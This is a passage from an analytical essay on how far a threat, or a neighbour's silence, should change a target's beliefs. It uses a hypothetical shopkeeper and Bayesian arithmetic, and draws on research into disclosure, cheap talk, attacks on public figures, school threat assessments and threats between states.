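The rule for predicting the next case makes this contrast easy to see. If the shopkeeper has checked $n$ residents and found $k$ punishers, the probability that the next one is a punisher is

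$$\frac{k+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=99$, the formula describes the Beta(1,99) town, where each punisher she finds raises the probability that the next resident is one. With $\alpha=-10$ and $\beta=-990$, it becomes $(10-k)/(1000-n)$ and describes the town with exactly ten punishers, where each one she finds lowers that probability. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap built his inductive logic on rules of this form. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) points out that the parameters must be all positive or all negative, and that they must be positive if the sequence could go on forever, so negative values apply only to a closed group.

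It also matters which group is closed. Suppose she knows that a region of 100,000 people, including her town, contains exactly 1,000 punishers. She still gives each person a 1% chance of being a punisher, but the correlation is now only −1/99,999, so the other 999 residents of her town account for 1% of the offset. The rest falls on people elsewhere in the region, who may not know her shop exists.

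### When anyone could know the number

Detective stories are a familiar example. Ten guests are in a country house, exactly one of them is the murderer, and each has a 10% chance of being guilty. A bloodstained glove found in the butler's room raises his chance to 55% and lowers the other nine guests' to 5% each. The inference is correct, and the drop is noticeable because the group is small. But the inference depends entirely on there being exactly one murderer. If any number of guests might have taken part, the glove could make the cook more likely to be guilty too.

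Outside fiction, Bonassi and colleagues mention a sweepstake with a fixed prize budget and a vase planted with many seedlings. One entrant's win leaves less money for the others, and one seedling's growth uses up water and light the others need. In both cases the limited supply restricts the total, even if nobody can predict which individuals will do well. Their other example is litters of pigs. Biologists have found that the number of males in a litter varies less than it would if each piglet's sex were independent of the others', possibly because of changes in the parents' hormone levels.

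The shopkeeper would be in this position only if something limited the number of window-breakers. Perhaps a committee bought exactly ten bricks and gave them to ten residents, the builder's merchant told her so, and nobody else will use anything but a brick. She would also have to be sure that none of the ten had lost interest. It's hard to think of many real threats that come with information like this, since a person who knows exactly how many enemies she has usually knows who some of them are.

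Even with such a tip, she learns only what the fixed total implies. Before the letter, she expected ten broken windows if she opened on Sunday, and she still expects ten. The letter gives her no extra reason to close, but the offset doesn't reduce the original danger.

The stronger version of the argument does worse, because it requires the expected damage from closing to rise. Suppose she knows that there are exactly ten punishers and exactly one contrary agent. After A's letter, her credence that A is the contrary agent falls slightly, and her credence that B is rises by a minute amount. But she still expects to lose one window by closing, because fixing the number of contrary agents also fixes the expected damage.

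More likely, the argument appeals to people because they confuse an expected number, such as "ten punishers on average", with a known one, such as "ten punishers". *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, 2000) models people who make this sort of error. They watch independent events but predict as if signals were drawn without replacement from a small urn, so that the proportions must come out right by the time the urn is empty. The urn is like the known-number town with a smaller population. The mistake disappears as the urn grows.

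Rabin reports an experiment that closely matches the shopkeeper's situation. The experimenters told subjects that the average IQ of a city's eighth graders is 100, that 50 of these children had been selected at random, and that the first child tested had an IQ of 150. They then asked what average to expect for all 50. The answer is 101, because the other 49 still have an expected average of 100. In Abraham and Schulz's version, 13 of the 22 subjects said 100 and only 3 said 101. For 100 to be right, the other 49 children would have to average about 98.98, but the first child's score is no reason to expect less of them. Lowering the estimate for each of the other 999 residents from 1% to 0.97% would be the same mistake.

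Tversky and Kahneman (1982) describe the error as a belief that sampling corrects itself, when in fact "deviations are not canceled as sampling proceeds, they are merely diluted". One child with an IQ of 150 hardly affects the average of 5,000 children, but no one has to score lower for that to happen. A's extra 0.28 of an expected window is similarly small next to the ten the shopkeeper already expected. Dilution may well be what people have in mind when they feel that one threat among a thousand silent residents can't matter much. It gives the shopkeeper a reason not to panic, but it doesn't make any of the other residents less dangerous. Economists are still studying the belief in self-correction. Noor and Payró (2026), in *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers*, model people who act as if a coin's bias changed with its history to bring the results back into line.

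Expecting an offset can be rational. Rabin allows that his subjects may fully understand independent processes and only underestimate how common they are. *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (2024) goes further, arguing that sound Bayesian reasoning can lead to the gambler's expectation. It considers a group of Bayesians who don't know what causes a sequence of events and then watch unbiased data from an independent process. They rule out "streaky" explanations faster than "switchy" ones, so most of them come to expect too much switching, although they all move toward the truth. A shopkeeper who had watched threats come and go for years might form a similar expectation, based on her hypotheses about how the residents are connected and what she had seen of them. The silent-agents argument is an attempt to derive the offset from the theorem alone, without any such hypotheses or observations.

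### Links that run through conduct

So far A's letter has mattered only as a sign of what A is like, but other people also hear about threats, copy them and resent them. If B has a particular relationship with A, he's no longer exchangeable with the rest of the town, and the effect on him can be much larger than a few hundredths of a point.

One person's threat can make others more likely to do harm, because they may imitate it. Suppose B has no strong views on Sunday trading, but A would boast in the pub about sending his letter. The shopkeeper thinks there's a 2% chance that someone like B would hear about it and decide to break a window himself if she opened. If her overall credence that B would break a window is 1% before the post comes, it must be 0.945% if A doesn't write and about 2.9% if he does. The rise doesn't depend on A's sincerity, because B may be serious even if A is bluffing,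 as he probably is.

Shared orders can have a stronger effect. Suppose A and B belong to the same chapel, and there's a 0.5% chance that its minister has told every member to break a window if the shop opens. Without such an order, each member has about a 0.5% chance of being a punisher, independently of the others, so each starts at 1% as before. If A is a punisher, there's a 50% chance that he is acting on orders, in which case B is a punisher too. A's letter therefore raises the probability that B is a punisher from 1% to nearly 15%. In Mai's terms, the order is a latent factor, a hidden cause that makes the members' probabilities of being punishers depend on one another, though they would be independent if she knew whether the order had been given. The chapel may have forty silent members, and after A's letter each of them should worry her far more than a stranger would.

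Rivalry can strengthen the argument. If B is A's opponent on the parish council and can't bear to see him get his way, B might break a window because she gave in to A. A's letter then makes B less likely to be a punisher and more likely to be a contrary agent. The stronger version of the argument requires this shift, which the letter doesn't usually produce. If the letter raised her credence that B was a contrary agent from 0.1% to 5%, about half a dozen rivals like him would offset the whole rise in her credence about A. But she has to know about the feud, and people who have never thought about A don't provide the same offset, even if there are a thousand of them.

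One threat can also make another unnecessary. Suppose B wants the shop shut on Sundays as much as A does, but decides not to send the shopkeeper a threatening letter because he hears that A has already sent one. B would still break a window if she opened, so A's letter has made him less likely to threaten her but no less likely to punish her. If she treats those two probabilities as the same, she will wrongly think that A's letter has made B less dangerous. She can also infer less about B from his silence than she could have if A hadn't written.

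## What an agent's silence shows

The shopkeeper learns more about B from his silence than from A's letter. The likelihood ratio for silence is 0.2 divided by 0.98, or about 0.2, so when she finishes the pile and finds nothing from B, her credence that he is a punisher falls from 1% to 0.21%, as it would have for A had A sent nothing. The drop is small in absolute terms, but it removes most of the danger she had seen in him.

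*Conservation of Expected Evidence* argues that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, contrary to the familiar saying, and treats this rule as a special case of the theorem. *Absence of Evidence* defends the same rule with the example of unicorns. People have explored most of the world's land mass, and they would be less likely to have found no unicorns if any existed.

The saying is right about cases where nobody looked. As *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* points out, "there is no evidence of Bigfoot" could mean that explorers searched for him and failed, or that nobody searched, and only the first counts against Bigfoot. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, imagine an early twentieth-century astrophysicist testing whether a planet called Vulcan is disturbing Mercury's orbit. He keeps looking, finds nothing and concludes that Vulcan doesn't exist. This is reasonable only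 if his telescope would probably have shown the planet if it existed.

For a silent agent, the equivalent of the telescope is a means of making a threat. Suppose B is at sea until spring and can't get a letter to the shop. He would be silent whether or not he was a punisher, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her credence stays at 1%. The same is true of a resident who hasn't heard that she might open on Sundays. If half the town is cut off in ways like these and she doesn't know which half, silence lowers her credence in any one resident to 0.61%, the same figure as when the post loses half of all letters.

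Nearly everyone on earth is silent about the shop because they have never heard of it, and such people probably make up most of any very large group of silent agents. They are very unlikely to break the shop's windows, but the shopkeeper can infer that from their distance and ignorance, so their silence adds no evidence.

Even when everyone can write, silence is reassuring only if punishers are more likely to write than other people. Silence can also change which kind of punisher she should worry about. Suppose again that four-fifths of punishers always write and the rest never do. B's silence rules out that he is a punisher who always writes, and raises her credence that he is one who never writes from 0.2% to 0.206%.

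An absence of sabotage can make a disciplined group of saboteurs more likely while making it less likely that there are any saboteurs at all. The first effect is about all that can be defended in the argument that an absence of sabotage pointed to a Fifth Column. Suppose three hypotheses each have a probability of one third: a disciplined group is waiting for a major strike, there are scattered saboteurs who would have acted by now, or there are no saboteurs. If nothing has happened, the second is ruled out, and the other two each rise from one third to one half. The probability that there are saboteurs of some kind therefore falls from two thirds to one half.

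### Adding up the town

The rise in the shopkeeper's credence from one threat equals the total fall from about 35 silences. She also expects about 35 silences for every letter, so before the post comes she expects the rises and falls across the town to cancel. Whether they do depends on how many people write. The table assumes the town with a known rate, where the residents are independent and she can work out each credence separately.

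| Letters received | Expected punishers among the writers | Expected punishers among the silent | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.34 |
| 28 | 8.06 | 2.00 | 10.06 |
| 60 | 17.27 | 1.93 | 19.20 |

With 28 letters, close to the number she expected, the total hardly moves from ten. With 60 it nearly doubles.

The row with one letter shows which part of the silent-agents argument is true. If she starts the morning knowing nothing and ends it with A's threat and 999 silences, the silences reduce her expected loss from opening by about 7.9 windows, while A's letter raises it by less than 0.3. She should be far less worried after going through the post than before, even though A has threatened her. A's letter is still bad news, since she would have been slightly safer without it.

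But if she gets no more than one letter from 1,000 residents that morning, she should doubt her own figures, which put the chance of that at about one in sixty billion. She has much more likely overestimated how readily people write, and if punishers rarely write, silence is weaker evidence that a resident is not a punisher.

Suppose the true rates of writing are 2.88% for punishers and 0.072% for everyone else. Punishers are still 40 times as likely to write, so A's letter again raises her credence that he is a punisher to 28.8%. But she should now expect one letter from the whole town, and silence lowers her credence for each of the others only from 1% to 0.972%. Her expected number of punishers is still ten.

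In this town the silent residents offset A's threat by almost exactly the amount that the fixed-total version requires. Each of them seems slightly less dangerous because of his own silence, which would have been just as reassuring if A had never written. The offset only returns her total risk to its starting level.

### Silence she already knew about

These totals apply when the shopkeeper learns about the letter and the silences at the same time. More often, when a threat arrives, she has known for some time that nobody else has made one.

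At the original rates, if 999 residents have already had their chance to write and let it pass, she expects 2.06 punishers among them after allowing for their silence. A is the only resident left, and he adds 0.01, for a total of 2.07. When his letter comes, the total rises to 2.34. Nothing offsets the rise, because she has learned nothing new about anyone else.

To get an offset, she would have to count the 999 silences a second time, which would be a mistake because her prior already included them when the letter arrived. Applying the same likelihood ratio again would lower her credence in each silent resident from 0.21% to 0.042%. Her total would then be 0.71, and A's threat would seem to have made her much safer.

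It's an easy mistake, because a threat draws attention to all the people who haven't made one. She may not have thought about B's silence until she read A's letter. If she really hadn't allowed for it, she should correct her old estimate now, but she could have made the same correction the day before. Her prior may also have allowed for silence without her noticing. If she took her 1% from the records of similar shops, where most residents had never threatened anyone, the figure already describes people who are mostly silent.

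A new silence is different because it gives her new evidence. Suppose A pins a copy of his demand to the church door with space for other signatures, and nobody signs for a week. If a punisher would have signed with probability 0.3 and anyone else with probability 0.02, her credence that each of the others is a punisher falls from 0.21% to 0.15%. Together, these drops lower the total by nearly 0.6 of a window, about twice what A's letter added.

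So a crowd that declines to join in a threat can outweigh it. This is probably the best case for the silent-agents argument, but it depends on the 0.3. If people who agree with A are happy to let him do the threatening, she learns much less from an empty sheet on the church door.

### When the total matters

The shopkeeper has been adding up punishers because opening on Sunday exposes her to all of them at once. Suppose Sunday trade is worth the price of five windows. Before the post arrives, she expects to lose ten windows by opening and one by closing, so she closes. If the post then brings a letter from A and nothing from the other 999, at the original rates, she expects to lose 2.34 windows by opening and about 1.01 by closing. Closing would now save her only 1.33 windows, so she opens. She would be right to defy A on the morning he threatened her, because the others stayed silent.

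If she already knew about the silences, she would already have decided to open when A wrote. His letter would raise the number of windows she expects to save by closing from 1.06 to 1.33, still well short of five.

Now suppose A demands a free loaf every week instead, and nobody else cares whether he gets one. Her credences about the other residents don't affect this choice, since they will treat her windows the same way whatever she does about the bread. She has to compare the cost of the bread with a 28.8% chance of a broken window, and neither changes however many other residents stay silent.

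The total also overstates the expected damage when several punishers would do no more harm than one. If the shop had only one window and every punisher would aim at it, she'd need the chance that there is at least one punisher. That chance is about 87% when she knows of the 999 silences but hasn't yet heard from A, and his letter raises it to 91%. This rise is much smaller than the rise in her credence about A because someone else would probably have broken the window anyway. Other people do make A's threat less important here, but only because some of them are probably punishers too.

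### Whether silence makes compliance dangerous

According to the stronger version of the argument, silent agents are more likely to punish her for complying. They would have to be contrary agents, and her prior for any given resident being one was 0.1%. Like everyone else who isn't a punisher, contrary agents are silent with probability 0.98, so after B's silence her credence that he is one is

$$\frac{0.98\times 0.001}{0.9722}\approx 0.1008\%$$

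So the stronger version is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is tiny. Across 999 silent residents and A, the expected number of contrary agents rises from 1 to about 1.008, so the town's silence adds less than a hundredth of a window to the expected damage from closing.

Different assumptions about contrary agents wouldn't make B's silence much stronger evidence that he is one. Silence has a probability of 97.22%, so it can multiply her credence in any hypothesis by at most 1/0.9722, or 1.029. Even if contrary agents never wrote a letter demanding closure, B's silence would raise her credence that he was one only to 0.1029%.

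Silence does noticeably change the balance between the two kinds of agent. Before the post, punishers outnumber contrary agents by ten to one. A contrary agent is 4.9 times as likely to be silent as a punisher, so among silent residents the ratio falls to about two to one. Punishers still outnumber contrary agents in this group, and the silent residents still give her a reason to close, worth about one window.

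For a silent resident to be more dangerous if she complies, the ratio has to fall below one. In symbols,

$$P(\text{contrary})\,P(\text{silent}\mid\text{contrary})>P(\text{punisher})\,P(\text{silent}\mid\text{punisher})$$

With her priors, this happens if punishers write more than about 90% of the time. If they write 95% of the time, the 999 silent residents include an expected 0.51 punishers and 1.01 contrary agents. A's letter adds 0.32 of a punisher, and opening is still safer by about a sixth of a window. So the stronger version's conclusion can be true, but the shopkeeper would need to be confident that nearly all punishers announce themselves and that the town has a fair number of contrary agents who don't.

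That second condition is odd, because if people who want the shop shut have a motive to threaten her, so do people who want it open. Suppose contrary agents write "I will break a window if you close" with probability 0.8 and otherwise send nothing. A resident who has sent neither kind of letter is then less likely to be either a punisher or a contrary agent. The credence that the resident is a contrary agent falls to about 0.02%, and punishers outnumber contrary agents among the silent by ten to one, as they did before the post.

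### Where silence is bad news

Economists have a theory in which silence can reveal everything an agent knows, usually something bad. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers what a seller will tell customers if he may stay silent but can't lie. In his example, a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and customers know that the seller knows how many. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples he could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. Since they assume the worst that fits his words, he does best to give the true number.

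Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose all numbers of apples are equally likely and customers at first assume that an unlabelled box holds the average, 50. Sellers with more than 50 will then label their boxes, so the unlabelled ones average 25. Once customers realise this, every seller with more than 25 labels his box, and the average drops to about 12. This continues until only the empty boxes have no label.

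Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide any of his data but can't misreport them, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The proof relies on conservation of expected evidence. The salesman could always report everything, so the report he chooses never leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than the full data would. But averaged over all the data he might have, both estimates must equal her prior estimate. Since the first is never below the second and their averages are the same, the two must be equal, except in cases with zero probability. The buyer therefore learns everything that matters to her decision from his report.

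Silence is evidence against whatever the silent party would have wanted the hearer to believe, which is why the shopkeeper finds it reassuring and Grossman's customers find it damning. A seller wants customers to believe that the box is full, so his silence suggests that it isn't. A resident who wants the shop shut wants the shopkeeper to believe that he will break a window, so his silence suggests that he won't. If punishers could prove their intentions without any loss to themselves, unravelling would reduce her credence in a silent punisher to zero instead of 0.21%.

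She could also face Grossman's kind of silence. Suppose the vicar asks every resident to sign a pledge to leave her windows alone, and 90% of harmless residents sign but only 30% of punishers do. The probability that a resident is a punisher is then 0.34% if he has signed and 6.6% if he hasn't. If the same resident has neither sent a threat nor signed the pledge, she should count the missing threat in his favour and the missing signature against him.

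Threats don't meet the conditions for complete unravelling. A threatening letter proves very little, because a bluffer can write the same one. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling breaks down if some types of sender have no message that sets them apart whatever the receiver believes. Punishers have no such message unless they can do something that a bluffer can't or won't copy.

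Writing a letter may also be costly, for instance if the police trace it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost alone doesn't prevent full disclosure. An equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if senders' gain from disclosing covers the cost in practically every case. Some punishers may gain too little from a Sunday closing to risk a letter, and their silence looks the same as a harmless resident's.

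The sender may also not know the answer. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this exception to Dye's 1985 work, in which the receiver can't tell whether a quiet sender is hiding something or has nothing to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a hedge fund with poor early results that passes itself off as a newer fund, which it can do because investors don't know when it began trading. A resident may be silent because he hasn't decided what he would do if the shop opened. He is a little like the man at sea, since he has no intention to announce yet.

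Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can check even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", and he suggests dropping that assumption as a next step. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes only that the rest are no better than the worst of those he reported. His silence about the rest tells her less than it would if he could have reported everything, so she doesn't assume that they are terrible.

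### How people read silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this theory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple game between senders, who had private information, and receivers, who had to act on what they were told. The subjects played at computer terminals without talking to each other. The researchers told them that their cash payment would depend partly on their own choices, partly on other people's and partly on chance.

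Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling did not lead to full disclosure. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Both the actions and the stated beliefs of many receivers indicated that they were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

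If customers assume that an unlabelled box holds 20 apples, any seller with fewer than 20 gains by leaving the label off. Unlabelled boxes then hold about ten apples on average, and customers keep paying for apples they don't get. A seller who foresees this has no reason to be more open.

The experiment didn't involve threats, so it's only indirect evidence about how people would interpret the silence of those who hadn't made one. If people generally infer too little from silence, the shopkeeper would go on overestimating the danger from her quiet neighbours until something like A's letter made her think about them. Her relief could then be justified, but it would be easy to mistake for an effect of the letter. She would also get little feedback, unlike a customer who can open an unlabelled box and count the apples, because if she closes on Sundays she never finds out which neighbours would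 have broken a window.

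## How well a threat predicts what the threatener will do

The likelihood ratio of 40 for A's letter came from invented figures, and it would be 1 or less if other people threatened the shopkeeper at least as readily as punishers did. The ratio for a real threat depends on what threateners want and what they stand to lose by making the threat. For a few kinds of threat, researchers have also counted what threateners went on to do.

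### Credibility and cheap talk

A threat is credible to the extent that the hearer expects the threatener to carry it out if she refuses. Fearon (2002) uses the word in this sense in describing classical deterrence theory, which predicts that more credible threats will deter better. Credibility is a problem because carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener in some way and, once the victim has refused, may gain him nothing. If the shop has been open all Sunday, a brick through the window that evening won't change that, and it could get A arrested. Unless he enjoys revenge or wants a reputation for keeping his word, he probably won't throw it, and the shopkeeper can work this out as soon as she reads the letter.

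The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote two classic books on threats in the 1960s, emphasised commitment as a solution. The threatener arranges things beforehand so that backing down would leave him worse off than going ahead. For example, A could bet his friends a month's wages that he will break the window if she opens. If he was bluffing before the bet, he may well be a punisher after it. The bet can change what he will do, unlike a letter, which can only reveal what he was already going to do.

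Schelling also distinguished deterrent threats, which are meant to keep someone from starting something, from compellent threats, which are meant to make someone change what she is already doing. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) reports that Schelling thought compellent threats were harder to believe because the threatener has to make the first move. A's letter is compellent if the shop already opens on Sundays and deterrent if the shopkeeper is only planning to open then.

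Economists call a letter "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and binds nobody. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982. In their model, a sender with private information sends such a message to a receiver, who then acts, and the message can convey more when the two want similar things. The model always has an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour from which nobody can gain by departing alone, in which messages carry no information. If the shopkeeper ignores every letter, residents have no reason to make their letters match their intentions, and she is right to ignore letters that don't.

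Cheap talk can separate people who care about Sunday trading from people who don't. It can't separate punishers from bluffers who want the shop shut just as much, because bluffers would copy any wording that made the shopkeeper more likely to close. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 residents want the shop shut, and ten of those 50 are punishers. All 50 write, and nobody else does. A fifth of the letters then come from punishers, so a letter raises her credence that its writer is a punisher from 1% to 20%. The likelihood ratio is about 25, even though nothing in the letters distinguishes the ten from the other 40.

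To be more convincing than that, A has to do something that bluffers are less willing to do. Suppose 5 of the 10 punishers sign their letters, and only 1 of the 40 bluffers does. A signed letter then comes from a punisher five times in six. An unsigned letter is less alarming than before, because only 5 of the remaining 44, about 11%, come from punishers.

### Attackers who threatened and threateners who attacked

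Research on real threats usually reports one of two percentages, which people often confuse: the share of attackers who had made a threat beforehand, or the share of threateners who go on to attack. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A state has a million adults, 20 of whom attack a public figure over some long period.

| What they sent the target beforehand | People | Attackers | Share who attacked |
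|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Strange letters without a threat | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Nothing | 999,500 | 13 | 0.0013% |

Hearing a threat should have raised the target's estimate of the chance that a given adult would attack from 20 in a million (0.002%) to 0.5%, a 250-fold increase. Only 0.5% of the threateners attacked, and only 5% of the attackers had made a threat, but neither figure alone shows how much more likely an attack was after a threat.

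How well a threat predicts an attack also depends on the comparison group. A threatener in this state is nearly 400 times as likely to attack as someone who sent nothing, but only a quarter as likely as someone who wrote strange letters without threatening. The likelihood ratio for a threat is about 250 across the whole population but about 0.35 among letter-writers, so an investigator who has a strange letter should worry less if it contains a threat.

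### Attacks on public figures

Between 1992 and 1997 the US Secret Service studied all 83 people it knew had attacked a prominent public official or figure in the United States since 1949, or had approached one in order to attack. *Assassination in the United States* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1999) examines their thinking and behavior in the days and weeks before each attack, including what they communicated and to whom. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (2000), a guide for police by the same researchers, reports that none of the 43 who attacked had sent the target a direct threat. Fewer than a tenth of all 83 had directly threatened either the target or a law enforcement agency.

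Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues, in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*, describe this as the difference between making a threat and posing one, and say that people who pose threats mostly don't make them. That claim is about attackers, and it doesn't imply that people who make threats are no more dangerous than anyone else. Both publications advise investigators not to ignore threats, though the guide adds that people who make them usually pose no real threat and lists other reasons for threatening an official, such as wanting attention, expressing anger or asking to be stopped.

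A later study, *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015* (Meloy and Amman, 2016), found a similar figure. It used news reports to identify 56 incidents involving 58 attackers. Information about prior threats was available for 39 of the attackers, and two of those (5%) had directly threatened the target. One told Madonna's bodyguard that he would cut her throat, and came onto her property nine weeks later. The other repeatedly shouted threats outside the office of a judge who had ruled against him over property tax, and eventually killed her. If all 19 of the remaining attackers had also made threats, the share would be 36%. The study excluded violence between intimate partners, so its figure does not apply to threats between them.

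To find out whether threateners are especially likely to act, researchers must study people who did nothing as well as people who attacked. *Threatening and otherwise inappropriate letters to members of the United States Congress* (1991) compared 43 letter-writers who tried to meet a member of Congress with 43 who didn't. Twenty of the 86 had threatened assassination. Threateners, whatever kind of threat they made, were significantly less likely to seek a meeting than people who wrote inappropriate letters without threats. *An epidemiological assessment of problematic contacts to members of Congress* (2002) also found, in 4,387 cases, that people who approached a member were less likely to have used threatening language and more likely to have asked for help.

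Within these groups, then, the likelihood ratio for a threat was below 1. But everyone in them had already attracted attention by making a threatening or otherwise worrying contact, as in the first two rows of the table. The studies didn't compare threateners with constituents who had never written. They also measured approaches, which can include visiting an office to ask for help, rather than assassination attempts. Half of the 86 letter-writers in the 1991 sample had sought a meeting, which is very unlikely to be true of letter-writers in general, so we can't use the sample to estimate what share of all threateners seek one.

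Results like these may not carry over even to similar groups. In a longer report, Dietz and Martell looked at 28 risk factors for approaching that were statistically significant in one of their two samples but not in the other. In the sample where each was not significant, eleven factors pointed in the expected direction, ten pointed the opposite way and seven made no difference, which is about what chance would produce.

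### Threats in schools

School studies usually start with threats and track what happens next, so they come closer to what the shopkeeper needs to know about A. Many American schools have staff teams that assess students reported for threatening behaviour and decide how to respond. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2026) analysed 14,126 such cases from 1,692 Florida schools. An attack followed in 1,533 cases (10.9%), and 38 cases (about one in 370) involved a serious injury.

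*BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of what happens after these assessments, describes a second large study, which covered 166 schools in five states and found an attempted attack in about 10% of cases. Two smaller studies in the review found rates of 2.5% and 17%. The University of Virginia reported an older Virginia figure of 3.3% (62 of 1,865 threats), and none of the 62 caused a serious injury. So the share of threateners who act varies several-fold even within one kind of institution.

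The acts counted as attacks are also often much milder than the word suggests. In the five-state study, 234 cases led to an attempt, and 177 of those attempts were carried out. Seven caused serious injury and 68 caused minor injury. A student who threatens to kill a classmate and later gets into a fight with him has done something to him, but much less than he threatened. If A sent a shopkeeper a letter threatening to break his window, and the shopkeeper later found only mud on the glass, he would probably say that A had been bluffing.

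The teams seem partly able to tell which threats are serious. They call a threat transient if they judge that the student doesn't mean it seriously, and substantive if it requires protective action. In the two large studies, students tried to carry out 7% or 8% of transient threats and about 30% of the most serious ones. Daviess notes that teams may have misjudged some transient cases, but that events after the assessment could also have made the situation worse. The review opens with the case of a Colorado student who killed another student and himself in 2013, after being assessed as a low-level risk despite a long history of threatening behaviour.

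In a smaller 2024 study, Kerere and Cornell found an even stronger association. Compared with cases that turned out to involve no threat, the odds of an attempt were 27 times as high for threats judged serious and 50 times as high for those judged very serious. In the Florida study the figures were about 12 and 13. Dewey Cornell is the main developer of the guidelines many of these teams use and disclosed a financial interest in them, so more evaluations by people without one would be useful. The students in the no-threat cases are also not typical of students who have never threatened anyone, because they had worried somebody enough to be assessed.

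The content and circumstances of a threat can matter as much as its existence. The 28.8% the shopkeeper calculated is an average over all the letters she might have received. Her credence should be higher if A names the window he will break and the times he has seen the shop unattended, provided that harmless letter-writers seldom give such detail. It should be lower if the letter is a scrawl from someone who sends one to every shop in the street.

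### Threats between states

Governments often make conditional threats in public, which gives researchers more data. Sechser collected 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 of them, or 41.4%.

This figure measures how often threats work, not how often states carry them out, because a target can give in to a bluff or defy a real threat. Sechser kept threats that look insincere in hindsight, since the target often couldn't have known that at the time. Some of these threateners may have hoped for an easy victory. Others may have intended to attack whatever the reply, as some scholars believe the United States did with Iraq in 2003. Austria seems to have made its July 1914 demands on Serbia harsh so that Serbia would refuse them.

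A state that intends to attack whether or not its demand is met is neither a bluffer nor a punisher. Its threat is good evidence that it will attack, but gives the hearer no reason to comply. The example of the shopkeeper's town left out such threateners, but a real hearer has to estimate both the chance of X if she refuses and the chance of X if she complies. The threat gives her a reason to comply only to the extent that the first chance is higher than the second.

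In Sechser's data, the target complied fully in 81 of 162 episodes (50%) when the threatening state mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, and in 6 of 48 (12.5%) when it did neither. This fits the idea that a threat is more convincing if a bluffer would be reluctant to copy it. However, states might mobilise mainly when they care most about the demand, and their targets might have given way without the troops. Sechser presents these figures as simple associations and recommends more rigorous models.

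In the same data, threats from democracies succeeded 40.0% of the time and threats from other states 42.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data therefore give less support to the well-known argument that democratic leaders can make credible threats because voters will punish them for backing down, which would work much like A's bet with his friends.

Threats from countries with more power to do harm weren't more successful. Nuclear states facing non-nuclear ones got full compliance in 18.2% of episodes, compared with 45.8% where the threatener had no such advantage. Only one of the six successful threats by nuclear states could plausibly have involved nuclear weapons. A severe punishment would do more harm, but the target may find it harder to believe that anyone would inflict it over a small demand.

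### Threats that nobody gets to test

None of these samples is a random selection of threats or of attackers, partly because a threat can lead to a response that stops the attack. Fein and Vossekuil's guide notes that a prompt response may have prevented or deterred many threateners from acting. A threatener whom the police talked out of attacking is counted as harmless and is missing from studies of attackers. The percentage of threateners who attack and the percentage of attackers who made a threat are therefore both too low. In the invented state with 200 threateners, suppose five would have attacked and police visits stopped four of them. Without the visits, 2.5% of threateners would have attacked instead of 0.5%, and 21% of attackers would have made a threat instead of 5%.

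School figures have the same problem, because the adults who record threats also try to prevent violence. The 10.9% in Florida is the rate after schools had a chance to intervene. The rate among students whose threats nobody reported could be higher, because nobody stepped in, or lower, because classmates had good reason not to take the threats seriously.

Threats that succeed are also untested. If the shopkeeper closes, A leaves her windows alone whether he was a punisher or a bluffer. Researchers can check follow-through only when somebody refuses, and people are more likely to refuse threats they don't believe. About 29 of every 100 letters like A's come from punishers. If shopkeepers give in to the 40 most convincing letters, and 20 of those come from punishers, only 9 of the 60 refused letters come from punishers. Anyone who counted broken windows would then put the follow-through rate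 at 15%, about half the true rate of 29%.

Research on deterrence has a similar problem. Sechser cites James Fearon's argument that states select themselves into crises. Potential attackers who would be discouraged by an alliance, or by another sign of a defender's interest in protecting a country, never start a crisis. Those who do start one are unusually determined, so these signs tend to accompany failed deterrence in the crises that occur. A researcher who looked only at crises might conclude that alliances don't deter.

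Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine show how hard it is to judge one case from the outside. The US broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 such threats between February 2022 and December 2024 (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Russia used no nuclear weapon in that period. Some commentators suggest that its leaders were bluffing and complain that the threats stopped Western governments from helping Ukraine to win, while others worry about blundering into nuclear war. If the threats did hold the West back, Russia got part of what it wanted, and even a sincere threatener would have had less reason to act. The 135 threats are also not independent tests of Russian intentions. If the same leaders would decide the same way each time, the whole series may be little more informative than a single observation.

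### Attackers who sent no warning

The share of attackers who had made a threat is close to what the shopkeeper needs for judging B, who has sent nothing, though it is the wrong figure for judging A. Since harmless people rarely threaten anyone, the likelihood ratio for silence is roughly the share of punishers who make no threat. At her original figures that was about 0.2, so silence removed most of the danger she had seen in B. In the Secret Service study, more than 90% of the attackers and near-attackers had not directly threatened the target or the police. If the same share of punishers in her town made no threat, B's silence would lower her credence only from 1% to a little over 0.9%.

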